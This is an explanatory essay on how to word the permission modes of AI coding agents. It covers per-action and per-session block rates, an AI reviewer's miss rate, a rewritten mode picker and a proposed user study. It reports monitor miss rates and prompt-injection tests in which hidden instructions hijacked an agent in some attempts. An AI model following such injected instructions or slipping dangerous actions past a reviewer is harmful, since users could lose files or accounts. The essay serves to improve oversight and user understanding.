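A percentage is clear only if the reader knows its denominator, the group it is a percentage of. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* (Trevena, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a doctor who tells patients that an antidepressant carries a 30–50% chance of sexual problems. The doctor means that 30–50% of patients will have problems, but some patients may think they will have problems in 30% of their own sexual encounters.

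Figures about agents can cause the same confusion, because block rates per action and per session can make one reviewer sound like two very different products. In one of Anthropic's tests, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of actions. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions included a block. The figures come from different users, and some of Gusto's blocks were presumably justified, but one reviewer could easily produce both. If it wrongly blocks 0.4% of actions, about 10% of sessions with 25 actions will include a wrongful block (1 − 0.996^25).

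*Evidence on Methods for Communicating Health-Related Probabilities* (Zikmund-Fisher, Benda and Ancker, 2025), which reviewed findings from 316 papers, found strong evidence for using the same denominator across options and against using phrases such as "1 in 250", which make risks seem larger. It is easier to compare "4 in 1,000" with "40 in 1,000" than "1 in 250" with "1 in 25". However, in *Exploring health literacy and preferences for risk communication among medical oncology patients*, 36% of patients understood risks with large denominators, while 61% to 65% understood those with small ones, such as 1 in 5. Serious mistakes by an agent may be too rare to express per 100 actions, so some readers will struggle with any accurate figure.

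Some risks depend on two facts, such as how many actions are dangerous and how many of those the reviewer stops. Natural frequencies, which count how many cases in a whole group fall into each part of it, can help people work out such risks. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, cite a meta-analysis in which 24% of people solved such problems with natural frequencies, compared with 4% with probabilities. However, *Do Different Mental Models Influence Cybersecurity Behavior?* found no benefit in a problem about internet security, where about 14.5% answered correctly with either format, though the question's loose wording may have hidden a difference. Most people answered incorrectly with either format, so setup text should give the calculated risk.

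### How to report a miss rate

A reviewer's miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that it allows. Anthropic reported a 17% miss rate in March 2026, and someone who reads "misses 17%" might conclude that 17% of the agent's actions are harmful. The real share depends on how often the agent attempts dangerous actions, which Anthropic has not published. Suppose 10 in 10,000 actions are dangerous, and the reviewer also blocks 0.4% of harmless ones.

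| | Reviewer blocks | Reviewer allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless actions | 40 | 9,950 | 9,990 |
| Total | 48 | 9,952 | 10,000 |

A company could write, "Out of 10,000 actions, we estimate that 10 are dangerous. The reviewer stops about 8 and misses about 2." The reviewer misses 17% of dangerous actions, which is about 0.02% of all actions here. The text has to include the estimate of 10 because the number of misses depends on it. If 100 of the 10,000 actions were dangerous, the same reviewer would miss 17.

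"0.02%" on its own could reassure people too much. An agent that takes 500 actions a day reaches 10,000 in 20 working days, so its user should expect about two missed dangerous actions a month. Trevena and colleagues advise including a time period for risks of this kind. The table also shows that 40 of the 48 blocks are false alarms. A user who sees only the blocks could decide the reviewer is overcautious and turn it off.

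The company also has to say which test its miss rate comes from. Anthropic's reviewer missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study and 7% of the attacks that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, created for a pilot project. The Apollo figure was 12% before Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, and Anthropic warned that it was not the miss rate on real traffic. In a test by Trajectory Labs, hidden instructions did not hijack the agent in any of 720 attempts with auto mode on. A marketing team could therefore cite 17%, 11%, 7% or 0%, each from a real test. The 17% is the most relevant to ordinary users because it comes from mistakes agents actually made, although there were only 52 of them.

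### Rewriting a picker

An invented agent has three modes. In "Ask", the user approves each change and command. In "Auto", a second AI model approves them instead, but asks the user before any files are permanently deleted. In both modes, a sandbox confines changes to the project folder and blocks the internet. "Full access" removes the sandbox and all checks. The table shows the text before and after applying the rules.

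| Part | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How do you want to work? | Who checks the agent's actions, and what can it change? |
| First mode | **Ask** Stay in control. | **You check, this folder** The agent asks before each change or command. If you approve a mistake, you could lose any file in this folder. |
| Second mode | **Auto (recommended)** Fast and safe. | **AI checks, this folder** A second AI model allows or blocks each action. It asks you before deleting files for good, but can miss a deletion hidden in a script. You could lose any file in this folder. |
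| Third mode | **Full access** Unlock everything. | **No checks, all files and accounts** Nothing reviews the agent's actions. A mistake could delete any file on this computer or send messages you can't take back. Use it only on a disposable machine with no accounts signed in. |
| First-run text | Auto gives you the best of both worlds. You can change this at any time. | We recommend "AI checks, this folder". Most commands are harmless. Out of 100 dangerous ones in our test, people stopped 14 and the AI stopped 89. You can't recover deleted files without a backup, so make one first. |
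| Notice of a changed default | Auto is now on. Enjoy fewer interruptions! [Got it] | New users now start with "AI checks, this folder". Your setting is still "You check, this folder". If you switch, a second AI model will decide for you in all future sessions. [Keep my setting] [Switch] |

The old question, like Antigravity's, was about working style, not risk. The first half of each new name identifies who or what checks the agent's actions, and the second half describes how far those actions can reach. Users can see from the names that the first two modes differ only in the checker, and that the third changes both the checker and the reach.

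The example now gives a reason for "Recommended", using figures from Anthropic's tester study. A real company would need its own figures. The text for the second mode addresses the situation of the user who approved dedupe.py, since a script can delete files without any command that looks like a deletion. In the notice, both buttons have the same size and colour, and closing the notice changes nothing.

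The most obvious drawback is length. Excluding the notice, the text grows from 34 words to 150. Most people could read that in under a minute, but many won't read it at all. Longer text can also be hard to understand. Yang and colleagues cite an audit in which official guides for American patients averaged 1,923 words and 449 patients answered only 52.7% of comprehension questions correctly. In a randomised study of 1,397 adults, people understood one-page versions better than a four-page guide, but were no better at applying the information to decisions. Hiding the details behind a link isn't a good way to save space, because people may not find them. Readers of three European leaflets found only 75% of the topics they looked for, though they understood about 90% of what they found.

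The long names also have to fit into a narrow status bar. A company could shorten "AI checks, this folder" to "AI checks" there, but users would then lose the reminder of the agent's reach during the session, when they may need it most.

The name "No checks" could also attract some people to the riskiest mode. Someone tired of approval prompts may want exactly that, whereas the name "Full access" didn't suggest there would be no prompts. The sentences below the name should discourage them, but the name is quicker to read. If a test showed that the new name attracted people with valuable files, the company could move the mode from the picker to the settings of disposable machines.

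The other changes reduce adoption. Some people will avoid the second mode after reading that it can miss a deletion, and some who would have accepted a pre-ticked box will keep their old setting.

### Do technical limits matter more than words?

A company might reasonably put its effort into better sandboxes and reviewers instead of better wording. Tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs support this view. Hidden instructions hijacked an OpenAI model in 19.03% of attempts with Codex in Full Access mode and in 5.83% with Auto-review. Changing the mode cut successful attacks by more than two-thirds without requiring anyone to read a warning. The tests didn't include the safeguards in OpenAI's own browser extension, so real rates may be lower.

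Blocking a harmful action should come first wherever engineers can do it reliably. Claude Code's reviewer is now designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

But users of all four coding agents can turn the limits off, and 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode. Names and setup text influence who keeps the limits on and how people behave within them. Some of the practitioners interviewed by Salerno and colleagues pay less attention to prompts when the agent works in a controlled environment. That is sensible if they know what the sandbox covers, but dangerous if they think it protects files that it doesn't.

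### Can accurate text make people less safe?

An accurate warning can lead people to avoid a small risk by taking a larger one. Büchter and colleagues describe a 1995 scare in Britain, when doctors and the media warned that newer contraceptive pills raised the risk of blood clots by 100%. The absolute increase was 0.014%, but many women stopped taking the pill, which led to many unwanted pregnancies and abortions.

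The rewritten picker could have a similar effect if it sends people back to approval prompts they no longer read. Suppose 100 people switch from the second mode to the first because of the sentence about missed deletions, and each then encounters one dangerous command. At the rates in Anthropic's tester study, the reviewer would have stopped 89 of these commands, but the people would stop only about 14, so about 75 more dangerous commands would run as a result of the warning.

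The same rewrite may also persuade people to leave the mode with no checks. If 85 of them switch to the second mode, the reviewer stops about 76 commands that would otherwise have run, which roughly cancels the harm. Fewer than 85 might be enough, since a command in the mode with no checks can reach the whole computer. But if the text mainly frightens people already in the second mode, it does more harm than good.

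Describing the failures of every mode in the same terms is better than making the warning vaguer, which would lead users to trust the reviewer with folders that have no backup. The rewritten first-run text gives the results for people and for the AI out of the same 100 dangerous commands, so a reader who is worried about the reviewer can see that approving by hand is not a safe alternative. The text for the first mode also describes what happens if the user approves a mistake.

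This comparison also has a weakness, because it relies on one company's study that used swapped commands. Nobody has published a comparable figure for how well people catch the subtler mistakes that occur in real work.

### Designing the missing test

The rewritten picker changes both the names and the text, so a test should vary the names, the default and the setup text independently. The researchers would randomly assign each participant to one of two versions of each, which gives eight combinations.

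| What varies | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Names | "Ask", "Auto", "Full access" | "You check, this folder" and the other two new names |
| Default | The user approves each action | A second AI model approves each action |
| Setup text | Benefits only | Benefits and limits, equally prominent |

The modes would work the same way in every version. Participants would see the setup screen, keep or change the default, and then supervise a simulated agent. Yan's procedure is a good starting point. It presents the agent's work as one day with a morning, an afternoon and an evening, and gives everyone the same description of each action. On the consent screen, Yan describes the study as being about collaboration with an AI assistant and asks people to answer carefully. A new test should leave out the request to answer carefully, since no product makes one before a prompt. Dangerous actions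 should also be much rarer than Yan's seven in 18, even though this makes the session longer.

The researchers would measure three outcomes on the day:

- **Comprehension.** Participants answer questions such as "Can the agent delete a file in this folder without asking you?" The researchers choose the most important questions in advance and report each one separately, because an average can hide a serious gap. On an American label for naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, 98.2% of people understood that they should give the first dose, but only 81.1% got the whole emergency sequence right.
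- **Mode chosen.** Each participant picks a mode for a folder with a backup and for one that holds the only copy of something valuable. Text that improves calibration should widen the difference between the two choices, while text that merely frightens people should make both more cautious.
- **Dangerous actions caught.** The researchers count every dangerous action that gets through, whichever mode the participant chose, along with the harmless actions that participants or the reviewer refuse. Comparing only people in the same mode would miss the effect of wording that moves people between modes.

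About a month later, participants would answer the same questions and complete a second simulated day, without seeing the setup text again. Drivers forgot limitations they had not encountered on the road, so a gain in comprehension could fade here too.

The sample size depends on the smallest effect worth finding. Suppose 60% of people answer a comprehension question correctly with the old names, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 70%. For the usual 5% significance level and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real), the number of people per group is:

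n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.65 × 0.35) + 0.84 × √(0.60 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.30)]² ÷ (0.70 − 0.60)² ≈ 356

Here 1.96 comes from the significance level, 0.84 from the power, and 0.65 is the average of the two rates.

One study can test changes to the names, the default and the setup text together. With 89 people in each of the eight combinations, or 712 in total, 356 people see each version of the names, the default and the setup text. If 30% don't return after a month, the researchers need to recruit about 1,020 people to keep the same statistical power at the follow-up.

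That sample is large enough to measure the average effect of each change, but not to establish whether good text can make up for a bad name. Testing that requires comparing the effect of the names under one text with their effect under the other. Detecting a 10-point difference takes about four times as many people, or roughly 2,850. A company with millions of users could easily reach that number by showing the eight versions to new customers, but it would have to measure dangerous actions in a simulation or with harmless test prompts.
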